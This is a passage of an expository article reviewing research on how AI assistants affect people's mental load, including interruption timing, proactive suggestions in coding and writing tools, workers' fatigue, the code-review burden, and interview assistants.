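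But the shortest answer isn't necessarily the easiest to judge. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw 15 questions with AI answers of varying length, some right and some wrong, and had to say whether the AI was correct. They generally went along with the AI. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* reports that, in a similar experiment, when the AI's reasoning was wrong, people spotted the error more accurately with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones.

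That result makes sense, because if the assistant tells the analyst only "10%", she has nothing to check except the number, while in a two-page answer a faulty assumption can sit in the middle of the second page, where she may no longer be reading closely. However, the experimenters recorded neither reading time nor load, so they can't tell whether people missed errors in long answers because they were overloaded or because they skimmed. They also had no group that answered the questions without AI. And a medium length that works for one short question may not be right for an answer about a company's finances.

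Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* distinguishes length from readability, vocabulary variety, information density and formatting. An assistant told to be brief could fit the same six points into three sentences, and the analyst would scroll less but still have to think through all six.

AI can also lower load, particularly when its text replaces something worse. In the note-taking experiment by Chen and colleagues, students found finished AI notes far easier to read than a raw transcript, though they scored lower on the test afterwards. Similarly, replacing those three long web pages with a clear paragraph about discount rates would lower the analyst's load, even if a third of the paragraph was irrelevant.

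The valuation study proposes changing the structure of answers more than the amount of help. The assistant would keep track of the user's current subtask, answer that concisely, and put anything else in a section the user can choose to open. The analyst would see the 10% and the reasons for it, with a line below offering comparable companies. Research on teaching gives this approach some support, because learners cope better with complex material when it arrives in segments. The researchers also suggest that the assistant could ask the user to confirm the scope before answering, although they accept that a badly framed question is one more thing to deal with.

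They have not tested either design. Optional sections save reading, but people may never open the one that contains an important warning. Optional sections may also suit beginners better than experts. Educational psychologists have found that support that helps novices can hinder people who already know the subject, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect. An expert who wanted the comparable companies from the start would have to open section after section to find them.

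## What an unrequested suggestion costs a person working alone

The answer about the discount rate didn't interrupt the analyst valuing the bakery chain, because she was waiting for it. An hour later, while forecasting the chain's cash flow, she realises that the new ovens will reduce next year's cash by much more than next year's profit. She is looking for the right row in the spreadsheet when the assistant offers to check her tax rate. The offer is sensible, but this time she has to read and judge a message while holding on to a half-finished thought.

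### Losing a goal and getting it back

An interruption like this makes the analyst suspend her goal of entering the cost of the ovens. She reads the message and decides whether to check the tax rate now, later or never. Then she has to recover her goal by working out which row she wanted and why. Psychologists call the time between the end of the interruption and her first action back on the original task the resumption lag. This adds to the time she spends on the message itself.

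One explanation for the lag, proposed by Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton in 2002, is that a suspended goal fades in memory while a person attends to something else. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested this in three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute. People took longer to resume after longer interruptions and after more demanding ones, which give people less chance to silently rehearse the goal. Experiments have found a delay even after an interruption of only a quarter of a second.

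In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (2006), Hodgetts and Jones found the same pattern in a puzzle that people solve by planning a series of moves. Retrieving the next move was harder after longer or more complex interruptions. On this evidence, the tax message would do more harm if it set the analyst thinking about tax than if she could easily dismiss it.

In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (2003), Trafton, Altmann and colleagues studied the "interruption lag", the short interval between an alert and the interruption itself. People who can use that interval to note what they were about to do find it easier to resume. Hodgetts and Jones confirmed this benefit in a further series of experiments, and found that resuming was harder if the visual cues on the screen had changed in the meantime. An assistant that rearranges the spreadsheet while the analyst is reading its message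 would therefore remove some of the cues that could remind her of the ovens.

These laboratory tasks used brief interruptions, so their results don't show how many seconds or minutes an analyst loses. They explain why a breakpoint, a natural boundary between two pieces of work, is a less disruptive time to interrupt. Once she has entered the ovens and saved the file, she has little left to suspend and rebuild. Mental workload also tends to fall at such boundaries, according to 2005 research by Shamsi Iqbal, Brian Bailey and others, cited in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

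### Horvitz's rule

Waiting for a breakpoint also has a drawback, because the help may arrive too late. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, treated the choice as a bet in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He had built LookOut, a program that scanned each email a person opened, estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule a meeting, and could then fill in the calendar.

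There are four possible outcomes, because the person either wants help or doesn't, and the software either speaks or stays silent. Let *b* be how much better off she is if the software speaks when she wants help, compared with silence. Let *c* be how much worse off she is if it speaks when she doesn't. If *p* is the probability that she wants help, speaking is the better bet when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

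Suppose a wanted check of the tax rate saves the analyst four minutes and an unwanted offer wastes one. The assistant should speak if the chance that she wants the check is greater than 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. At 30%, speaking saves her half a minute on average (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1), while at 10% it wastes half a minute.

The threshold depends on her situation. If she is so absorbed that she loses four minutes to an unwanted offer, it rises to 0.5. If she is in a hurry and going without help would hurt more, *b* grows and the threshold falls. Before a deadline she may well be both absorbed and in a hurry, and then the two effects work in opposite directions.

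Horvitz also considered having the assistant ask first, as in "Shall I check the tax rate?" An unwanted question usually wastes less time than an unwanted action, but asking saves a little less time than helping right away when the person wants help. Suppose a wanted question saves 3.5 minutes and an unwanted one wastes 15 seconds. The assistant should stay silent if the probability that the person wants help is below about 7%, ask if it is between 7% and 60%, and act without asking if it is above 60%.

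LookOut used a separate model to time its offers. People spent more time on longer emails before they were ready for the calendar, so the program waited longer to offer it. Horvitz describes how the program worked but reports no test of whether it saved anyone time.

The arithmetic is easy, but all three quantities are hard to know. Software has to infer whether the analyst wants help from signs such as a pause in typing, which might mean she is stuck, thinking or away from her desk.

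The benefit of an unrequested suggestion depends on whether it is right and how quickly the person would have managed without it. If working out the answer would teach the person something, the time saved overstates the benefit. But people often don't ask for help they could use. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on online questionnaires in which often fewer than 10% of respondents opened optional explanations.

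The harm may be the hardest of the three to see. The analyst can close the message in a second and then spend twenty more looking for her row, but a log of her clicks would record only the first second. Applying the rule to one message at a time also leaves out how the harm builds up. After the tenth unwanted offer, she may switch the assistant off and lose the good suggestions as well.

### Which moments work

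In *Assistance or Disruption*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students write three small Python programs, each with a different version of a GPT-4 assistant. The first version responded only to requests, including comments typed in the code. The second also sent messages and edited code without being asked. The third did the same but showed what the AI was doing, with its own moving cursor and a "Thinking..." bubble, and let students attach conversations to particular lines of code.

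The two proactive versions intervened 398 times. In 53.3% of cases the student took up the help, for instance by replying or adopting the code. In 12.1% the intervention disrupted the work, meaning the student turned to it, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or undid it. The students ignored or didn't notice the other 34.7%. They may still have glanced at messages they ignored, so probably more than 12.1% of the interventions broke a student's concentration.

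The students found both proactive versions clearly more disruptive than the request-only version. On a seven-point scale, they rated the request-only version 1.6, the second version 4.6 and the third 3.8. According to the paper's abstract, the visible cursor and attached conversations reduced disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

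Three of the assistant's six triggers worked well. Students took up 73% of the suggestions that appeared after they pasted in several lines of code, 69% of those after they wrote a comment and 67% of those after they ran the program. Just after running a program is close to an ideal time to interrupt a student, who has finished something, is waiting for a result and may have an error message to deal with.

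The other triggers did worse:

- **Finishing a block of code** is also a boundary, but students ignored about half of these messages. Many merely acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed anything else.
- **Selecting text** for 15 seconds was supposed to show interest in a passage. Some students select text out of habit, to keep their own eyes on it.
- **Doing nothing** for 30 seconds was supposed to show low mental workload. Students said that they were often thinking hard at those moments, and preferred to ask for help once they had failed to solve the problem themselves.

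Comments also worked poorly for some people, despite the high average. One student wrote them as personal notes and would have found it distracting if the AI treated them as instructions.

Disruptions also varied with the students' stage of work. The paper reports that writing new code produced the most disruptions (18), but this stage accounted for 38% of all interactions with the AI and only 33% of disruptions, so it wasn't unusually disruptive. Debugging accounted for 26% of interactions but only four disruptions. Someone whose program has just failed is more likely to want help, although two students opposed it even then, because they feared the AI would introduce more errors.

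Kuo and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory. With JetBrains, a company that makes programming software, they added unrequested suggestions about code quality to one of its products. Fifteen professional developers used it in their ordinary work for five days in mid-2025 and completed the surveys. The usage logs record 229 interventions in all. They cover 18 machines on the first day but only eight by the fifth.

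Developers opened 52% of the suggestions that appeared after a commit (saving a finished set of changes to the project's history) and 46% of those that appeared when the software classified a request as ambiguous. They opened only 31% of those that appeared after they rejected an edit by the AI, and actively dismissed 62%. One developer said these suggestions felt "like advertisement". The paper sometimes calls opened suggestions "accepted", but opening one only means agreeing to look at it. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions in the chat as reliable.

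The rates hardly changed over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the appeal was more than novelty. Or the people who disliked the suggestions may have stopped using the product.

Writing has fewer clear boundaries than programming. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a large software company an editor with AI "partners" that they could configure. A writer might create one to look for missing evidence, and choose whether it should run a check after a pause, at the end of a sentence or when the writer selected some text. A Gemini model then determined whether the writer's condition for a comment was met, such as a claim that lacked support.

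Over a week, in 66 writing sessions, the partners offered 1,100 suggestions and the writers ignored 58.3% of them. They ignored 64.4% of those offered after a pause, 55.9% at the end of a sentence and 35.2% after the writer selected text. Pauses were a poor time to offer suggestions for the same reason idleness was in the coding study. A writer who has stopped typing may be stuck or may be composing the next sentence.

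| Moment of the suggestion | Taken up or opened | Study |
|---|---|---|
| After pasting several lines of code | 73% | Pu and colleagues |
| After writing a comment in code | 69% | Pu and colleagues |
| After running a program | 67% | Pu and colleagues |
| After selecting text in a document | 65% | Zhang and colleagues |
| After a commit | 52% | Kuo and colleagues |
| After an ambiguous request | 46% | Kuo and colleagues |
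| At the end of a sentence | 44% | Zhang and colleagues |
| After a pause in writing | 36% | Zhang and colleagues |
| After rejecting an AI edit | 31% | Kuo and colleagues |

The studies counted take-up differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Text selection worked poorly as a trigger for the students but best for the writers, probably because the writers had chosen it. Someone who knows that selecting a paragraph will bring up the assistant can select one to ask for help.

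If opening a suggestion counts as wanting it, Horvitz's rule justifies an offer after a rejected edit, where the rate is 31%, only if the benefit of a wanted suggestion is at least 2.2 times the harm of an unwanted one. At 73%, the benefit can be less than half the harm. But people also open suggestions out of curiosity, and find some of them useless, so these rates are at best a rough guide to *p*.

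None of the three studies varied timing alone. Developers received an offer to review finished work after a commit, but after a rejected edit they received more help with something they had just turned down, which might have been unwelcome at any time. A cleaner experiment would deliver the same suggestion at randomly chosen moments. Still, the advantage of breakpoints fits the older psychology research, and people are plausibly more willing to look at advice when they have just finished something.

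### Quicker reading, but no quicker work

Two of these studies found that people dealt with help more quickly when they hadn't requested it. In the coding experiment, students spent about 35 seconds interpreting each response from the request-only version and 19 or 20 seconds on each response from the proactive versions. Kuo and colleagues report an average of 45.4 seconds for unrequested suggestions and 101.4 for requested ones, which they interpret as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand.

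There is a simpler explanation for the developers' times. Most of the unrequested suggestions were patches, which they could apply with a click. Example snippets, which they had to adapt, made up 42% of the requested suggestions and 15% of the unrequested ones. People who ask for help may also have harder problems. Timing stopped when a developer accepted or copied the code, so the averages leave out suggestions that someone read carefully and then abandoned.

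The statistical test is also doubtful. It requires matched pairs, such as two measurements of the same person, but Kuo and colleagues drew sessions at random to make the two groups equal in size.

The students read more quickly but did not finish their tasks any sooner. The average task took 16 minutes and 46 seconds, with no significant difference between the three versions of the assistant, even though some students said the proactive ones made them more efficient. With only 18 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest time saving, but it provides no evidence that shorter reading times outweighed the extra interruptions.

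### Making a wrong guess cheap

The writers in Zhang and colleagues' study received about one suggestion a minute and ignored most of them, yet they rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for usefulness and 7.9 for timeliness. The design of the suggestions probably explains much of this. An AI partner first appeared as a small tag at the side of the page, and the tag faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing. The writer had to click to see the suggestion, which was usually a question, and the AI changed the document only if the writer told it to.

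In Horvitz's rule, such a tag reduces *c*. If ignoring a tag takes three seconds and a useful suggestion saves four minutes, the threshold falls to about 1%, so even an assistant that guesses poorly can be justified in making suggestions. The tag may also work like the interruption lag in the laboratory, giving the writer time to finish the sentence between noticing a message and having to read it.

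The researchers didn't measure how long writers took to recover after ignoring a tag, so we don't know whether ignoring one disrupts them so little. The study also had no comparison group. Its participants already used AI for writing at least weekly, and the researchers asked them to keep confidential work out of the editor, so the writing that mattered most to them was probably missing.

A quiet signal is also easy to miss when the suggestion is important. If the analyst's tax rate is wrong, she has 15 seconds to notice before the tag fades. Pu and colleagues suggest making signals more prominent for more important actions, so that a syntax error gets a red underline while a larger edit is plainly visible. To do that, the software has to estimate how important its own suggestion is, which means estimating *b* again.

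### Timing help by skin conductance

A pause is a poor clue to what somebody needs, but software can also measure the person more directly. Liu and colleagues tried this with 32 people who answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat under stress or effort, and the software also tracked hesitant mouse movements. When its estimate of overload crossed a threshold, it offered to explain part of the question, using Llama 2, an AI model from 2023.

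After each question, the system adjusted the threshold. If someone had received no offer and answered wrongly, the system lowered it sharply, making the next offer more likely. If someone declined help and answered correctly, the system raised it by the same amount. For comparison, each person also answered one block of questions with the adjustments reversed and one with random adjustments.

| | Properly adjusted | Random | Reversed |
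|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Correct guesses about whether the person needed help | 61% | 48% | 43% |
| Average offers accepted, out of 20 questions | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the differences in correct answers. The study's headline gain of 21% compares the best condition with a practice block in which people had no help and scored 41%. Adjusting the threshold can explain only the gap of seven to 11 percentage points between the conditions with help, and some of that gap may come from the amount of help people accepted.

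The experiment also can't show that the electrodes were useful, because all three conditions used the same sensors and differed only in a rule that depended on whether each answer was right. The system also had advance information about which questions were difficult. An assistant watching the analyst would have neither kind of information, since nobody has marked her valuation yet. Even with both, the system misjudged whether people needed help about four times in ten, and it offered help on 14 of the 20 questions.

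Thirty of the 32 participants said the offers didn't disrupt them, but the quiz was also easy to resume after an interruption because each question was short and self-contained. In the interviews, some people described a different problem, saying they had sat waiting for help that never appeared.

A deeper difficulty with using load to time help is that a person under heavy load is more likely to need help but also has more to lose from an interruption. This gives some support both to the research on interruption, which recommends speaking when load is low, and to Liu and colleagues' system, which spoke when it was high. Suppose the analyst's load rises, and with it the chance that she wants help goes from 20% to 50%, while the time lost to an unwanted offer goes from one minute to four. The threshold for speaking also rises from 20% to 50%, so speaking still only breaks even. Even a perfect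 measurement of her load would not settle whether to speak, because the software would also need to know whether she was making progress.

Sensing also means monitoring the person. The writing editor sent each draft to an AI model along with the last 15 seconds of keystrokes, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such records can expose sensitive text and clues to the writer's identity. They recommend keeping the data on the user's own device or deleting it quickly, and letting people pause the monitoring. Skin conductance would add a record of stress, including stress unrelated to work. Liu and colleagues expect smartwatches to replace the electrodes, which would make the measurement more comfortable and easier to leave running all day.

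None of these studies tested whether employees would accept this. Twenty-two of Liu and colleagues' participants said they liked unrequested help, but they were volunteers in an hour-long experiment with no manager involved. An analyst whose employer could see how often she seemed overloaded would have good reason to refuse. Protecting workers' privacy also limits what researchers can learn. Kuo and colleagues collected no source code and kept their usage logs anonymous, so they couldn't tell whether the developers who dismissed the most suggestions were also the ones who found them annoying.

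Timing suggestions by ordinary events in the software would be less intrusive. A program already registers when someone saves a file or runs code, and these events reveal much less about the person than sweat does. No study here compared them with bodily signals, so it is unknown whether sensors would improve the timing. The analyst could also set the timing herself, as the writers did, by telling the assistant to hold its suggestions until she saves the spreadsheet. The tax message would then reach her after she had dealt with the ovens, though it would come too late if she emailed her figures before saving.

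## Supervising AI through the working day

The analyst valuing the bakery chain has so far dealt with one message at a time. Suppose that a year later she starts each morning by giving work to three AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One collects figures on comparable companies, another rebuilds the cash-flow forecast and a third drafts the report. She does little of the valuation herself. She writes instructions, looks for signs that an agent is making mistakes, and checks one agent's work while the other two are still running. Every switch between them makes her suspend one goal and recover another, much as an interruption does. Whether her day is easier than before depends on how much checking the work needs and on what fills the hours she has saved.

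### "AI brain fry"

In March 2026, researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside named the tiredness that such a day might cause "brain fry". *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), their article in Harvard Business Review, draws on a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. The survey asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" that exceeded their cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. The rate was highest in marketing, at 26%, as ITPro reports.

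The survey connects this strain with overseeing AI more than with using it. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, put 14% more mental effort into their jobs and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Self-reported productivity was higher among people with up to three AI tools but fell sharply among those with four or more. Workers with brain fry reported making more mistakes, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of the rest.

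The results for burnout, a chronic state of exhaustion and negative feelings about work, were more favourable than those for brain fry, a short-term overload. BCG found less emotional exhaustion, which is part of burnout, where AI replaced repetitive tasks. An assistant that files the analyst's expenses could therefore make her job less tiring, although supervising three agents makes it more tiring.

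These findings all come from self-reports at a single point in time, so they can't establish cause. An overworked manager may both supervise more tools and feel more tired, and somebody who already wants to leave may describe every part of the job more harshly. To answer the main question, people also had to diagnose the cause of their own fatigue. Without the same question about email or spreadsheets, it is hard to tell whether 14% is a lot. BCG, a consultancy, also has a commercial interest in problems that better management can solve, and it found less brain fry where managers offered training and support.

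### Work that expands

From April to December 2025, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the working day at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They spent two days a week on site and conducted more than 40 interviews.

AI had intensified work there, Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done. They sent requests to an AI at lunch, before meetings or in the evening, so work spread into former pauses. They also worked on several tasks at once, and some ran multiple agents. Mindful Leader's *The Cost of AI* (2026) gives examples of the wider roles, such as designers who began writing copy and engineers who began drafting documentation.

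The company hadn't told anyone to do this. In Ye's account, people did more because they could, expectations rose to match, and the extra effort became normal. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded that "you just work the same amount or even more." Employees often enjoyed the momentum of a single task but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back over all their work. A questionnaire given after one task, as is usual in laboratory studies, could therefore miss the problem.

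The study is good evidence of how work can intensify, but weaker evidence of how often or how much it does. It covers one company and has no comparison group, and the published accounts are based on observation and interviews instead of measured workloads. Ye and Ranganathan recommend batching AI output that isn't urgent and protecting periods of focus, which fits the research on breakpoints, but they haven't tested either remedy.

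Sometimes the pressure comes from managers. A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, said that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster". Being responsible for the results also adds to the effort. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a developer described working harder with AI and checking its results line by line, because "I'm accountable for it". Developers in *From Gains to Strains* (2025) complained about having to review poor AI-written code and documents from colleagues. In such cases, using AI to save time on writing means that colleagues spend more time reviewing.

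### Who reviews twice as much code?

Software companies' records can be used to measure this shift. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague reviews before it is added to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

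| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target. AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and the company was changing in other ways. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

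Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled. But a smaller share of pull requests reached a human, so the number each reviewer looked at grew to roughly 1.5 or 1.6 times its earlier level. Most of that increase was in approvals without a written comment, which doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

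A reviewer who approves code without comment might have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or only glanced at it. The two look the same in the records, and nobody measured the reviewers' mental load. Still, the company relied on software for much of the work of handling the extra code, and people do not seem to have reviewed everything as thoroughly as before.

When reviews did involve discussion, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled requests also attracted slightly more comments, but no more rounds of revision.

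The quality measures are somewhat reassuring. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature from the same author. These measures would miss a fault that shows up months later, or code that nobody on the team understands. The company had newer code and larger AI budgets than many others, so He and colleagues regard the productivity gains they measured as an upper bound for the industry.

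The records also provide a rare measurement of intensification. Developers went from about 14 active days a month to 15, and activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total. Pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. Extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain associated with AI use. The days became much denser, at least in code produced, as one would expect from the Berkeley interviews. This doesn't show how dense they felt, since an agent may have written most of that code.

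### Where the saved time went

For most office workers, who don't write code, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial of Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and writing programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes the six-month trial, which covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms. The firms gave Copilot to a random selection of these workers, so differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to one group being keener on AI.

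Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced that by 1.3 hours, or by an estimated 3.6 hours for regular users. The workers replied to about as many conversations as before. Time spent on email outside working hours also fell, by 18 minutes a week across everyone with access.

People did not spend the saved time in more meetings. Time in video meetings rose by about five minutes a week, but that difference could easily be due to chance, as could the change in time spent in Word. People also did not complete more documents overall. The trial did find 1.4 more hours a week of "concentration time", defined as any stretch of at least half an hour in the working day without email activity. That could include hard thinking, chat messages or a long coffee break, so the trial shows that Copilot freed time from email but not whether people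 rested.

Surveys disagree about how workers use the time AI saves them. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard in which chatbot users put most of the time they saved into other work. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) conclude that Korean workers instead took the gains mainly as leisure during working hours. Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 people in May and June 2025. Those who had used AI in the previous week reported that it reduced their working time by an average of 3.8%, though about half had saved almost nothing. People who saved more time did not report producing more.

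Suh and Oh's figures don't fully support their conclusion about leisure. Leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. A saving of 3.8% on, say, 35 hours of active work is about an hour and 20 minutes. That leaves more than half of the saved time unexplained, and some of it may have gone to other tasks. People also had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, which is hard to do accurately. But the survey is evidence against the idea that AI always fills the time it frees. People who saved more time were more satisfied with their work, even after Suh and Oh allowed for changes in output.

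ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) reports much larger changes. ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks employees' computer activity, compared 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they began using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat by 145%, and on every other category of work by at least 27%. These increases are hard to attribute entirely to AI, because the average workday across ActivTrak's full dataset shrank slightly between 2023 and 2025, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes. Some people may have started using AI just as they took on a new job or a busy project.

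The Copilot trial is better evidence of how an assistant affects email, because it assigned Copilot at random. However, it took place when these tools were new, and few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot. Once everyone can produce messages quickly, everyone may have more to read, and a trial that gives an assistant to scattered individuals would not measure that.

ActivTrak's data also give mixed evidence of exhaustion. Focused time fell by 23 minutes a day among AI users and barely changed among non-users, and ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) shows longer weekend sessions. But the company's measure of burnout risk, which it derives from computer activity, fell by 22% across all employees. People can evidently be interrupted more without working longer days, and software that counts hours may not detect their fatigue.

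### Do people need easy tasks to recover?

If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, what remains may be harder on average. An analyst who used to spend half an hour after lunch copying figures into a table may now leave that to an agent and go straight from checking one forecast to the next. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, quotes the psychotherapist Amy Morin, who argues that boring tasks give the brain a break and that people would tire much faster if they did demanding work all day.

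The main research offered in support is a University of Texas study, which found that short, undemanding pauses raised productivity, while longer breaks such as lunch made it harder to resume work. The study didn't involve AI, and copying figures isn't an undemanding pause, because it takes attention and an error in the table could ruin the valuation. The study supports giving the analyst a few quiet minutes between forecasts, which she could have without doing any data entry.

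In BCG's results, people whose AI tools replaced repetitive work reported less emotional exhaustion, which suggests that losing such work can be a relief. This is consistent with Morin, because a job can be less draining over several months and still make for a more tiring afternoon. Much may also depend on what replaces the repetitive work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) raises the case of call centres where AI handles routine enquiries and leaves staff with a stream of difficult ones, but treats the effect on stress as an open question.

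The Berkeley study gives better grounds for concern about rest, but the rest its employees lost was actual pauses. They filled lunch breaks and the minutes before meetings with requests to an AI. To test whether easy tasks also provide rest, an employer could let AI handle the routine work for a randomly chosen half of its staff, keep everyone's breaks and total hours the same, and compare fatigue and errors at the end of the day.

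## How an assistant disturbs a live conversation

When the analyst works alone, a slow or distracting assistant wastes only her time. Suppose she now has a video call with the founder of the bakery chain to ask about its leases and plans. An assistant listens and suggests questions in a panel beside the founder's face. If the analyst stops to read one, the founder sees her eyes move and has to guess why she has gone quiet.

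### How quickly people take turns

People leave very little time between turns. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared 10 languages, from those of traditional indigenous communities to major world languages. Speakers of all 10 avoided talking over each other and kept silences short. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives an average gap of about 0.2 seconds before answers to yes-or-no questions, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to just under half a second in Danish.

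The average gap between turns depends on the method and the community. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* lists studies of English with averages from 0.24 to 0.48 seconds. A more recent analysis of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 0.06 seconds. Speakers of Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, took an average of 0.75 seconds to answer a question, according to *Expanded transition spaces*. Even 0.75 seconds is much less time than anyone needs to read a suggested question and decide whether to ask it.

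These gaps are shorter than the time it takes to retrieve and prepare a word, which is at least 0.6 seconds. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains that people start planning a reply while the other person is still talking, which is mentally demanding. The analyst is therefore already listening and planning a reply as the founder finishes an answer, which is when a suggestion is likely to appear.

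### What a short silence does

Koudenburg, Postmes and Gordijn (*Disrupting the flow*, 2011) tested the effect of a single pause on 60 students. Some watched a six-minute video of three women chatting and imagined being one of them, Linda. After four minutes, Linda says that a teacher who has sex with students should be fired immediately. The other two women then move on to something else, immediately in one version and after four seconds of silence in the other.

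Students who saw the version with the silence reported less belonging (4.89 against 5.66 on a seven-point scale) and more rejection (2.80 against 1.90). They also thought the group agreed less. Yet they don't seem to have noticed the silence, since both sets of viewers estimated the pause at a little over three seconds. A third set of students read the script and saw photos instead of the video. They answered much like those who saw the smooth version, which suggests that people expect conversation to flow and notice how they feel when it doesn't.

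The silence followed a debatable opinion, so it was easy to take as disapproval. The students also only imagined themselves in the conversation. UKrant's *Awkward silences*, an article in a university newspaper, describes a live version in which two actors fell silent for more than four seconds. The people they were talking to felt hurt, excluded or even threatened afterwards.

*Conversational Flow Promotes Solidarity* (Koudenburg, Postmes and Gordijn, 2013) studied real conversations with a much shorter delay. Pairs of strangers talked about holidays over headsets for five minutes, and for half of the pairs the sound lagged by one second in the second half of the conversation. Those pairs rated their sense of belonging 0.88 points lower on a nine-point scale. Among 134 visitors to a job fair who talked over video, a delay of 1.5 seconds had a smaller effect that was only just statistically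 significant (p = 0.047).

At the job fair, some pairs saw an on-screen notice that the connection was causing the delay, but it made no difference to their sense of belonging. So telling the founder that the software is slow might not fully repair the damage. But the experiments don't show how much harm the analyst's pauses would do, because a lag on the line affects every exchange and both speakers, while an assistant causes an occasional pause.

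### Four ways to disturb a call

Silence is not the only problem. An assistant can disturb the analyst's call in four ways:

- She splits her attention between the panel and the founder, and misses part of an answer.
- She waits for a suggestion, and the founder has to wait too.
- An assistant with a voice takes a turn in the conversation, and the two of them have to respond to it or talk over it.
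- One of them says something different, or says nothing, because the software is listening or seems to be judging.

These disturbances can occur together. A person waiting for a suggestion is usually also watching the screen, and may be wondering what the other person makes of the pause.

### Interviewing with ProbeAssist

*The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026) describes ProbeAssist, an assistant the researchers built to suggest follow-up questions during research interviews. The interviewer sees an AI panel to the right of the video call, while the interviewee sees an ordinary call. ProbeAssist uses a version of GPT-4o, which was already old when the study appeared in September 2026.

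In the on-demand version, the interviewer presses a button and gets up to three short phrases summarising the latest answer, with up to two hints about what to explore. When the interviewee seems to have finished answering, the proactive version displays either advice to move on or a complete question of no more than 15 words.

Eighteen people with an average of 3.6 years' interviewing experience each conducted three online interviews, on time management, team projects and relations with a supervisor. They always did the first without AI, and the other two with different versions of the AI, in varying order. The same research assistant played the interviewee every time, though the interviewers believed she had been specially recruited. She answered from her own experience and was told to leave some things unsaid, which gave the interviewers plenty to follow up.

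| | No AI | On demand | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions per interview | 5.83 | 9.83 | 8.72 |
| Thought up by the interviewer | 5.83 | 6.44 | 5.72 |
| Suggested or inspired by the AI | – | 3.39 | 3.00 |
| Length of interview, in minutes | 10.12 | 13.76 | 12.65 |
| Follow-up questions per minute | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Average time to generate a suggestion | – | 3.3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

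The AI's questions added to the interviewers' own rather than replacing them. Much of the increase in questions came from longer interviews, and the number of questions per minute rose by only about 20% to 24%. Some of that rise may be due to practice, since by the second interview everyone had warmed up and already knew the interviewee. Participants rated the quality of interviews with AI slightly higher (6.04 and 5.90 out of 7, against 5.56 without it), but nobody assessed whether the extra answers contained anything useful.

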